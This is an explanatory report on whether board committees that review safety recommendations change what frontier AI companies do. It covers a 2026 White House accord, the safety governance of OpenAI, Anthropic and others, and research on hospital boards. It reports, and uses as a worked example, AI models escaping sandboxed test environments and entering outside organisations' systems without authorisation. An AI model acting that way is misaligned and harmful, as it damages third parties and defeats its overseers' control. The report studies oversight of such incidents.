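# Whether board-level review of safety recommendations changes what frontier AI companies do

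## What is board-level review of safety recommendations?

In board-level review of safety recommendations, a committee of an organisation's directors receives reports of safety problems, along with the changes that staff or outside reviewers propose, and makes sure that someone decides on each proposal. Hospitals have worked this way for decades. Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, increasingly promise to do the same. It is fairly easy to find out whether a company has such a committee, but much harder to find out whether the committee changes what the company does.

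### Boards, executives and safety groups

A board is the group of directors who are legally responsible for overseeing an organisation and its executives. It appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the largest decisions, while executives run the organisation day to day. Directors of a big company typically meet several times a year. Most have other work, and much of what they know about the company comes from papers that executives prepare.

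A full board has little time for any single subject, so it hands some to committees of a few directors each. The most familiar is the audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts and deals with its outside auditor. A written charter usually sets out what a committee may see and decide. Some committees can act for the whole board, while others can only advise it. Independent directors are, roughly, those who do not work for the company and have no business or family tie to it strong enough to sway their judgement.

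AI companies also have safety groups below the board, such as a team that tests new models or a panel of senior staff that advises on whether to release them. The members are employees, so the chief executive can usually overrule them or move them to other work, whereas a board committee can question the chief executive and expect answers. But a tester who watched a model misbehave will usually understand the problem better than the directors do, and they may hear of it only if somebody includes it in their board papers.

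### From a finding to a lasting change

A safety finding is a statement from a test, audit, investigation or staff warning that something is or may be unsafe. A safety recommendation is a proposed change in response to a finding. A decision is a choice to carry out, postpone or refuse that change, made by someone with the authority to do so. A committee can discuss a report of findings at length without deciding anything, and its minutes can still accurately record that it reviewed the report.

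A recommendation is advisory if its recipient has no legal duty to carry it out. It can still be binding in practice if not carrying it out requires a recorded decision and has some negative consequence for the recipient.

Between the finding and a change that lasts there are several steps, and different people are responsible for them.

| Step | Who usually takes it | What exists afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
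| Finding | Testers, auditors or other staff | A written account of the problem |
| Recommendation | The same people, or a review group | A proposed change |
| Report to the board | Executives or the head of safety | An item in the committee's papers |
| Recorded response | The committee, or an executive who answers to it | A yes, no or not yet, with a reason, a responsible person and a date |
| Action | The responsible person | The change itself |
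| Independent check | Someone who does not answer to that person | A test result |
| Lasting effect | The same checker, months later | A second test result |

Suppose a company tests its models as agents, letting them run commands on a computer on their own. The tests run in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that should have no route to the internet. In April, in 3 of 200 test runs, a model reaches an outside website through the server from which the sandbox downloads software. A tester notices and writes it up. The tester could instead have taken the three runs for a glitch, or kept quiet because a launch was two weeks away, and the matter would have ended there.

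The tester's team proposes that the company close this route and build the block into every new sandbox by default. This is a strong action, meaning one that changes equipment, systems or defaults. Reminding engineers to check the network settings would be a weak action, because it works only while people remember. A recommendation can also fail because it is vague. If the write-up ends with "improve network isolation", nobody can tell later whether anyone has done it.

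The head of safety then decides what to report to the board committee, which meets every quarter. There are two hundred open items and room for twelve in the report, so this recommendation may get its own line, be counted in a percentage on a chart, or be left out. The reporting cadence (how often, and after which events, safety information reaches the board) determines whether the directors hear about it in April or in July, when customers may already be using the model.

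Suppose the item reaches the committee, which accepts the recommendation, makes the head of infrastructure responsible and sets a deadline of September 30. The committee could reasonably have refused if the block would have crippled testing and another safeguard did the same job. A refusal with a recorded reason is still a decision that someone can review after an accident. It would be worse if the minutes recorded only that the directors discussed the matter and thanked the team.

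The engineers then have to do the work, possibly while a product launch needs the same people. If they manage it, the head of infrastructure marks the item closed, which means only that the person responsible reports it done. The item is verified when someone independent of that person confirms it. In this case, a tester from another department tries the old route in all ten of the company's sandboxes and finds it blocked in all but one, which a contractor had set up from an older template. Without that test, the directors would have seen the item listed as complete.

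Six months later, the company opens a new testing site, and an engineer copies the older template, which reopens the route. Follow-through includes catching this, because it means carrying out an accepted recommendation and checking that the change works and lasts. The company could find the problem by repeating the test, but not by checking the original paperwork.

Directors take part directly in only two of these steps, the report and the response. Staff and outside reviewers do the rest, and the argument for board review is that they do it better when directors ask for evidence. This is difficult to prove. If the engineers had blocked the route on the afternoon the tester found it, the company would have become safer without any contribution from the committee. Board review makes a difference only when the fix would otherwise have come later, in a weaker form or not at all, and counting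 meetings held or items closed cannot show whether that was the case.

### Why the question is pressing

The sandbox example is invented, but AI companies have had similar findings. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by late September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed cases in which models got beyond their test environments.

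On September 29, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as summarised by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, writes that the newspaper had seen company emails, and that executives called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. On this account, staff raised the problem in time, but executives did not respond adequately.

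That same day, the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump at the White House. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the text, and Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

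Press reports give the document two names. According to the news agency ANI, the signed text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ANI's report, which includes most of the document's wording, appears in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Duball also uses that title, which is more likely to be the formal one. Basu and Mascellino call the document the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Trump posted the document, which has one page of commitments and one page of signatures, on his social network, Truth Social.

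Another copy of the ANI report, Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), quotes much of the passage on what the accord calls "four layers of controls and audits". Each company is to have:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
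2. an internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the people running the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

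On paper, then, the committee has a duty to see that problems are fixed. But the accord gives the internal team the same duty, in almost the same words, and does not divide the work between the two. It also does not call for a recorded response to each recommendation. It provides for findings, reports to the board and some independent checking, and leaves each company to arrange the steps in between.

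The design closely resembles how listed companies oversee their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. In the United States, listed companies must also publish their audited accounts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can penalise a company that misleads investors. The accord, by contrast, sets no penalty for a company that omits a layer and names nobody to enforce its terms. It also does not require anyone to publish what the auditors find or what the committee does about it, even though one of its stated aims is to give the public confidence in the technology.

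Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also argued that the companies would police one another because their own businesses were at stake (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). House Speaker Mike Johnson told the same reporters that it was a voluntary "statement of principles". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, who holds that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord allows for later laws.

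Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. OpenAI, for example, already had a Safety and Security Committee, through which the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security across OpenAI. So if a committee meets in 2027, that alone will not show that the accord changed anything.

The accord contained no dates. Those came from the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force. Trump announced it on October 4, with the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission at its head (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

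At a December 3 meeting with the task force, the six companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. The promise about boards is weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review its compliance with the accord. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A committee could hold its first meeting a month after the company hired its auditor, with no audit report to read. It could also conclude that the company complies because the team and the auditor exist, without considering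 any recommendations.

### Why hospitals are the comparison

Board committees at AI companies are too few and too new for anyone to measure their effect with much confidence. Hospital boards have done a similar job for far longer. Many of their members have no medical training, yet they are responsible for overseeing the safety of specialists' work. They often delegate this to a board quality committee, which reviews accident reports, inspection results and investigators' recommendations. There are also thousands of hospitals, and researchers have compared what their boards do with the care patients receive and with patient death rates.

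## What powers do the boards of AI companies have over safety?

The boards of frontier AI companies have very different powers over safety. At OpenAI, a board committee can halt the release of a model. Anthropic has an outside trust that elects directors. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks that leave the decisions to managers. The White House accord would give every signatory a board committee, but it does not specify whether that committee could stop anything.

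The power to stop a release is of little use if nobody has to tell the directors about a problem, so reporting rules matter as much as formal powers. It also matters who can replace the directors. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. A board committee at any of these companies would ultimately depend on the goodwill of one or two people.

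### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on May 28 of that year, its initial role was to make recommendations to the full board, beginning with a 90-day review of the company's processes and safeguards. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, who is also the chief executive. The other five members were senior technical staff, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. Six of the nine original members therefore worked for OpenAI.

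After the review, the board rebuilt the committee without Altman or the staff. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the new committee could, "along with the full board", delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This wording left some doubt about whether the committee could delay a release by itself. The committee would also meet representatives of the safety and security teams. Executives would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it would receive regular reports on technical assessments and post-release monitoring, but OpenAI did not define "major" or "regular".

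### The agreements with California and Delaware

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. OpenAI, founded in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit based in California, moved its business into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter). The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors.

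State attorneys general supervise charities, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have contested OpenAI's recapitalization plan. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and OpenAI's are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both attorneys general agreed not to object, subject to conditions.

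Under those conditions, the Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation instead of moving to the company. It can require safeguards, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair must be a member of the Foundation's board but not of the company's.

The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI requires the company and the Foundation to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those subjects, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders. The same restriction applies to the committee's own decisions.

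These terms are unusually hard to undo, since most boards can abolish one of their committees at the next meeting. The OpenAI Foundation must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and disputes about the agreement go to the San Francisco Superior Court. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's separate mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year.

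It is unclear how far the approval right reaches. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution of September 2024 that defines the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore do not know which decisions count as "safety and security". Both states' terms give the committee oversight of model development as well as deployment. They mention halting a release but do not expressly mention halting a training run or an internal test. This matters because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were still in testing, so a committee that could act only at release would have been too late to prevent the break-in.

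### What the committee hears, and from whom

Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything further they receive about safety and security. This right is generous, but it depends on what executives choose to send the directors, and the clause doesn't entitle him to findings that never reach them.

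The committee can also require reports and information from management under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main rulebook for severe risks. But directors can only request a report on a problem they suspect, and neither the framework nor the agreements set a timetable for telling them about new problems.

There is also no public rule for emergencies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, describes a plan for handling safety incidents. Staff assess an incident's severity, notify "appropriate internal teams", and report to outside authorities where the law requires it. The published description does not mention the committee. The full plan may well mention it, but outsiders cannot assume that it does.

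Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI presents material updates to the framework to the committee "for oversight", and publishes the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. This is a weaker role than OpenAI promised in 2024, when it said the committee would approve the launch framework it was then planning. The unpublished contract may still require approval, but the public wording would allow executives to settle a new rule before the committee sees it.

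The committee also needs people to read what it receives. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that they had dedicated staff. Under the California agreement, the company must provide the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. But nine of the eleven Foundation directors who would settle such a dispute also sit on the company's board, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*.

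### Paul Christiano's appointment

The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board and the committee on September 9, 2026. The California agreement had given the Foundation a year to find a second director who would serve only on its board, and Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI act as people intend. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

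O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that the committee had four members in November 2025. If none of them has left, Christiano is the fifth. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also urged the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

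Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. In a footnote to its announcement of his appointment, the OpenAI Foundation says that, as an adviser, he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This probably means that he gives up that part of his government work and can take a full part in the committee's, since the same recusals on the committee would leave him almost nothing to do there. The arrangement prevents an OpenAI director from testing OpenAI's models, or those of its rivals, on the government's behalf.

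### The Safety Advisory Group belongs to management

OpenAI has another safety body with a similar name, the Safety Advisory Group. Its job is to examine each model that the Preparedness Framework covers before the model is released. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair.

The work begins with a report on what the model can do. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that could lead to severe harm. If so, staff prepare a second report on the planned safeguards, and the group judges whether these reduce the risk enough. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive or the designated person makes the final decision, and can do so without waiting for the group.

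Under the framework, the Safety and Security Committee can review decisions after management makes them, and the board can reverse them or order a different course. This process does not require executives to wait for the directors before a launch. The approval right in the California agreement, however, suggests that the committee gives its view beforehand.

The most likely explanation is that the framework is out of date. OpenAI last revised it in April 2025, six months before the reorganisation, and Not For Private Gain notes that it still describes the old corporate structure. The company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI could add one sentence to the new version stating whether a covered model needs the committee's approval before launch.

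### Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic divides oversight between its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust owns a special class of shares that lets it elect directors, and in April 2026 the directors it had chosen became a majority of the board.

The trustees' right to choose directors is powerful but slow to use. If they disliked the company's handling of a safety problem, they could choose different directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but that would do little about a model due for release within days. The Trust is also less secure than it looks, because Anthropic designed it so that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its rules without the trustees' consent.

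Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, applies to particular models. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8. The company publishes Risk Reports that describe what its models can do, how its safeguards work and whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

The policy describes its governance commitments as similar to those of the previous, 2025 version. Under that version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decided whether to go ahead with a model. Before proceeding, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust. Directors thus heard about decisions in time to object, but the executives did not need their agreement. The officer also had to update the board at least quarterly on confirmed breaches of the policy.

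Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, introduced a case in which both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, this applies when a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already create. Suppose a new Anthropic model could help criminals break into computer networks, and a rival already sells an equally capable one. Anthropic might argue that holding its own model back would protect nobody. The argument may be correct, but it also suits a company that wants to launch, so there is good reason to make executives persuade someone else.

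Version 3.2 gave the Trust further powers in April 2026. Trustees can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. Without that requirement, executives might choose people who are likely to agree with them. The company must also brief trustees regularly.

The 2026 policy, however, has made it harder for directors to argue against a release. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its models at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The company now separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry, and describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". Directors therefore have fewer fixed rules to cite. They will often have to argue that executives have weighed the risks and benefits wrongly, and the executives will usually know more about both.

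### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework centres on critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, if a model has reached such a level, Google makes it generally available only after an "appropriate" governance body judges the written case for its safety adequate. The February 2025 version gave examples of these bodies, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council.

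These internal councils have more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because a release cannot go ahead until they have given their judgement, but their members still work for the company. The framework gives Alphabet's board no part in the decision and sets no schedule for reporting to it. The board's Audit and Compliance Committee oversees risk across the business, so it must divide its attention between AI safety and matters such as accounts, privacy and lawsuits.

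Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 also leaves the decision to management. Staff assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and a leadership team then approves the release, requests more testing or requires more safeguards. Meta commits to not releasing a model whose risk stays "high" and to stopping development of one whose risk is "critical". The framework names no board committee to check whether the leadership team applied those labels honestly.

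Yet Meta has worked under a much stricter arrangement for privacy. Its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, made when it was still called Facebook, required an independent privacy committee of the board. An outside assessor had to report directly to that committee every quarter, and only a supermajority of the board could remove the committee's members. Meta's AI framework contains nothing close to this, though the company could reuse the design.

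xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 offers the least. It provides for "risk owners" among the staff, who are responsible for reducing particular risks, and for employees to report concerns anonymously. It assigns no task to a board committee, sets no reporting interval for directors and does not give any director a specific power to stop a release.

The directors of all three companies can still ask for safety reports and question the executives, like directors of any company. Some may do so often, but their companies' frameworks give them no written duty that outsiders could use to check their conduct.

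### Legal duties that reach the board

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

Such a company must give certain employees an anonymous channel for reporting. To use it, an employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share a report with an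 officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

SB 53's quarterly rule gives directors regular reports, but only on disclosures made through a channel for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester in the sandbox example wrote an ordinary report, so the rule would not have covered it. The rule also does not require directors to decide anything about the disclosures they receive.

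It is also unclear which OpenAI directors the rule covers. The Frontier Governance Framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC, an operating company, responsible for complying with the act, while the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. Kolter would probably see any disclosure made to the company's board, but because of the attorney general's agreement rather than the rule.

SB 53 also affects boards through the safety framework that large developers must publish and follow. The framework must include the internal governance practices that put it into effect, and a violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. California can therefore penalise a company if a board committee doesn't review certain findings, but only if the company's framework says that it will.

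That gives lawyers a reason to promise little. Not For Private Gain regards the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote partly for SB 53, as a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, the Frontier Governance Framework says only that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts. It does contain one duty towards the committee, which is to present material updates to it. This is therefore one of the few board commitments at OpenAI that SB 53 could help enforce.

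New York's RAISE Act adds little for directors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish a framework covering their governance practices and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The act has no equivalent of California's quarterly rule, so it does not determine when a board learns of an incident reported to the state.

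The European Union comes closest to expecting someone at board level to take charge of AI safety. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the governance commitments, and Meta refused to sign.

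Signatories to the code must divide responsibility for the most serious risks between those who oversee the work, the executives who manage it, the teams that carry it out and any auditors. A company can meet the oversight requirement by assigning it to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and the monitoring requirement by assigning it to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The board and senior management must also ensure that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This commitment to resources may be the most useful one for a committee of part-time directors. The code does not give the overseers a veto over releases.

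A company can meet a governance rule without strengthening its main committee. OpenAI, for example, has assigned oversight under the EU code to the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, and not to its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

### The powers compared

| Body | Who sits on it | What it receives, and when | Power over a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
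| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the Foundation; the chair is not on the company's board | Briefings on major releases, regular reports and anything it requests; no public timetable | Can require safeguards or halt the release |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | People whom the chief executive or a delegate appoints | Capability and safeguard reports on covered models | Advises; the chief executive or a delegate decides |
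| Anthropic's board | Directors, most of them chosen by the Trust | Under the 2025 policy, decisions before they take effect and quarterly updates on confirmed breaches | Must approve a risk report that relies partly on marginal risk |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake | Regular briefings; no public interval | Same approval as the board; can also request outside review and elect directors |
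| Google DeepMind's internal councils | Company staff | The safety case for a model at a critical capability level | General release waits for their judgement |
| Meta's leadership team | Managers | An assessment of the remaining risk before release | Approves the release or demands more work |
| Boards of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX | Directors, under controlling shareholders | No reporting rule in the AI safety frameworks | No specific power in the AI safety frameworks |

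## Do hospitals whose boards oversee quality give better care?

On average they do, at least in the United States, though usually only slightly better. American hospitals tend to score higher when the board has a quality committee, discusses quality at every meeting and judges the chief executive partly on the results. Studies in England have found weaker links or none. Nearly all of this research compares different hospitals at one point in time, so it can't show that the boards caused the difference. Reporting corrective actions to the board is the practice closest to board review of safety recommendations. In the main study that tested it, hospitals that did this scored no better than the rest.

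### Committees, treatment and deaths

The best-known figures come from a 2006 survey by The Governance Institute, a membership organisation that advises the boards of non-profit American hospitals. It asked hospital and health-system leaders 27 questions about how their boards dealt with quality. Joanna Jiang and Irene Fraser of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, analysed the answers with colleagues from the institute and published the results in 2008. According to AHRQ's *Hospital governing boards are actively engaged in quality oversight*, 61% of the chief executives who responded said their board had a quality committee. Hospitals with a committee had a death rate of 5.4% across six common conditions, against 6% at the others, a difference of six deaths per 1,000 patients.

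The same team's closer study a year later, *Board oversight of quality* (Jiang, Lockee and colleagues, 2009), compared the chief executives' answers with two kinds of official data on care at 490 hospitals. The first was process of care, the share of patients who received a treatment that guidelines recommend, such as aspirin after a heart attack. It covered 20 measures in four clinical areas. The second was risk-adjusted mortality, a death rate corrected for how ill the patients were on arrival, which the study measured with a composite of several indicators.

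The averages below come from *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, a systematic review by Parand, Dopson and colleagues (2014). In each pair, the first number is for hospitals whose boards followed the practice and the second is for the other hospitals. Higher numbers are better for process of care, and lower numbers are better for mortality.

| Board practice | Process of care (%) | Mortality composite | Significant difference? |
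| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has a quality committee | 83.8 / 80.2 | 6.2 / 7.9 | Yes |
| Has a specific item on quality in its meetings | 83.2 / 78.5 | 6.5 / 8.6 | Yes |
| Sets strategic goals for quality | 82.8 / 80.3 | 6.6 / 7.9 | Yes |
| Helps set the hospital's quality agenda | 83.2 / 80.9 | 6.4 / 7.7 | Yes |
| Links executives' evaluations to quality | 83.1 / 80.4 | 6.6 / 7.6 | Yes |
| Receives reports of corrective actions after adverse events | 82.5 / 81.8 | 7.0 / 6.6 | No |
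| Takes part in approving doctors' credentials | 82.8 / 81.5 | 6.9 / 6.9 | No |
| Gives new members an orientation on quality | 82.9 / 81.7 | 6.8 / 7.0 | No |
| Educates members about quality | 82.8 / 81.9 | 7.0 / 6.9 | No |

"Significant" here means that a difference this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the practice had no connection with the results. The link was also significant for a sixth practice, using a dashboard (a summary of key figures) that compared the hospital's data with national benchmarks. AHRQ's *Several practices of hospital governing boards are linked to improved quality* reports that hospitals did better still if the chief medical officer sat on the quality committee.

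Parand and colleagues give no unit for the mortality composite. It is probably a percentage, since the 2008 paper reported deaths that way and the numbers are of similar size. If so, hospitals with a committee had 17 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, almost three times the gap in the earlier paper. The two papers seem to draw on the same survey, so the larger gap probably comes from a different way of combining the death rates, and the papers shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

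A gap of 17 deaths per 1,000 is also suspiciously large. Hospitals with a committee gave the recommended treatments in only 36 more cases per 1,000. Even if many patients qualified for several treatments, a difference that small could hardly have saved so many lives. Either the committees greatly improved care that the process measures did not cover or, as seems more likely, their hospitals already had lower death rates for reasons the risk adjustment missed.

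### The missing effect of corrective actions

Some hospital boards receive reports of corrective actions, which describe what the hospital did after something went wrong. Hospitals whose boards received these reports scored 0.7 percentage points higher on process of care and had slightly worse mortality (7.0 against 6.6), but neither difference was significant.

The 2008 paper gives rough evidence against one possible explanation, that nearly every chief executive said yes. If 480 of the 490 boards had received such reports, the other ten would have been too few for a useful comparison. But in the 2008 sample, 83% of boards followed up corrective actions, about the same share as set strategic goals for quality (81.3%), yet in 2009 the hospitals whose boards set goals did significantly better on both measures.

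If those shares held across the 490 hospitals, about 83 boards did not follow up corrective actions and 92 did not set goals. The study therefore had nearly the same chance of detecting an effect of either practice, though it could have missed a smaller one. The two papers also worded the question differently, and a board that receives a report does not necessarily follow it up. Still, the popularity of follow-up does not by itself explain the null result.

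The choice of outcomes may explain more of it. A corrective action might follow a fall, a mix-up of medicines or an operation on the wrong knee. Preventing another such accident would do little to change the share of heart attack patients who receive aspirin, or the mortality figures. A fairer test would be whether the same kind of accident happened again, but the study did not measure that.

Hospitals with more accidents have more corrective actions to report. If reporting helps but the worst hospitals report the most, the two effects could cancel out. The slightly higher mortality among the hospitals that reported would fit this, though so small a difference could easily be chance.

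Finally, the survey question was too crude to distinguish passive directors from demanding ones. In the earlier example of a leaking sandbox, directors who saw the word "closed" on a chart and directors who demanded the tester's results would both have received a report. Counting them together will understate what the more demanding directors achieve. The null result therefore undermines the idea that sending directors a report is enough, but it does not show that board review of corrective actions is useless.

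The largest differences in the table were for having an item on quality in board meetings, which commits nobody to more than a discussion. The table therefore only partly supports the idea that boards improve care by setting goals and holding executives to them, and that merely receiving information does nothing.

### What board chairs told researchers

Jiang and her colleagues relied on chief executives' accounts of their own boards. Jha and Epstein (2010), in *Hospital governance and the quality of care*, surveyed board chairs instead. Of the 922 chairs of American hospital boards they approached, 722 (78%) replied. The survey took place between November 2007 and January 2008, according to *Quality of care low on hospital boards' priority list* (O'Reilly, 2009).

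The chairs reported that quality was on the agenda of every meeting at 63% of hospitals, but that only 42% of boards spent at least a fifth of their time on clinical quality. Quality was one of the two main criteria for judging the chief executive at 44% of boards. James Reinertsen, a consultant and former hospital chief executive, told O'Reilly that boards tend to assume care is already good and look for leaders who can handle finance and growth.

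Jha and Epstein then compared hospitals with high and low scores on 19 recommended practices for treating three conditions. Boards of high-scoring hospitals were more likely to have a quality committee, put quality on every agenda, spend at least 20% of their time on it and review a dashboard regularly. All four differences were statistically significant (p ≤ 0.003). These results agree with those of Jiang and colleagues, which came from a different survey with different respondents.

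The survey also exposed a weakness in relying on what board chairs report. *Effective Board Governance of Health System Quality* (Daley Ullem, Gandhi and colleagues, 2018) reports that leaders of low-scoring hospitals often rated their hospital's performance as better than it was. They were also less likely to review their dashboards regularly, which may be why they overrated it. If chairs misjudge the quality of care, for which official scores exist, they may well misjudge their own boards too.

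Jha and Epstein repeated their survey in England in 2013, and 132 of 171 board chairs replied. English chairs knew more about quality than American chairs and spent more time on it. Among the English chairs, 72% named patient safety or clinical effectiveness as the top priority for board oversight, compared with 31% of the Americans, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Hospital boards need more focus on quality of care*. But the link between the board's engagement and the hospital's scores was generally weaker than in the United States, which is some evidence that board attention doesn't reliably improve care. English chairs also overrated their hospitals just as much as American chairs did.

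The link may be weaker because most boards already pay close attention to quality, so the remaining differences between them are small and explain less of the variation in results. Or extra attention may bring diminishing returns. The American link may also have been due more to money and good management than to boards. The survey data are not enough to show which explanation is right.

### Managers as the missing link

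Directors do not treat patients, so they can influence care only through other people. In *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance*, Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015) used surveys of hospitals in the United States and England to examine one route, through the managers of clinical services. They scored boards on their attention to quality and use of data, and managers on how they ran operations, monitored performance, set targets and handled staff.

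According to Boivin (2015), in *Active Hospital Boards Linked to Better Clinical Outcomes*, the board survey covered topics such as whether board members had experience with quality and how often the subject came up. It also covered what the board did, including whether it set goals, spread them through the hospital and tied the chief executive's pay to safety.

Hospitals with better boards had better management, and hospitals with better management gave better care. Hospitals in the top half for board performance averaged 2.98 on the management score, against 2.70 for the rest, according to the trade publisher Relias Media. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) in the board score went with an increase of 0.297 standard deviations in the management score. If that were a simple correlation, differences between boards would account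 for about 9% of the variation in management scores.

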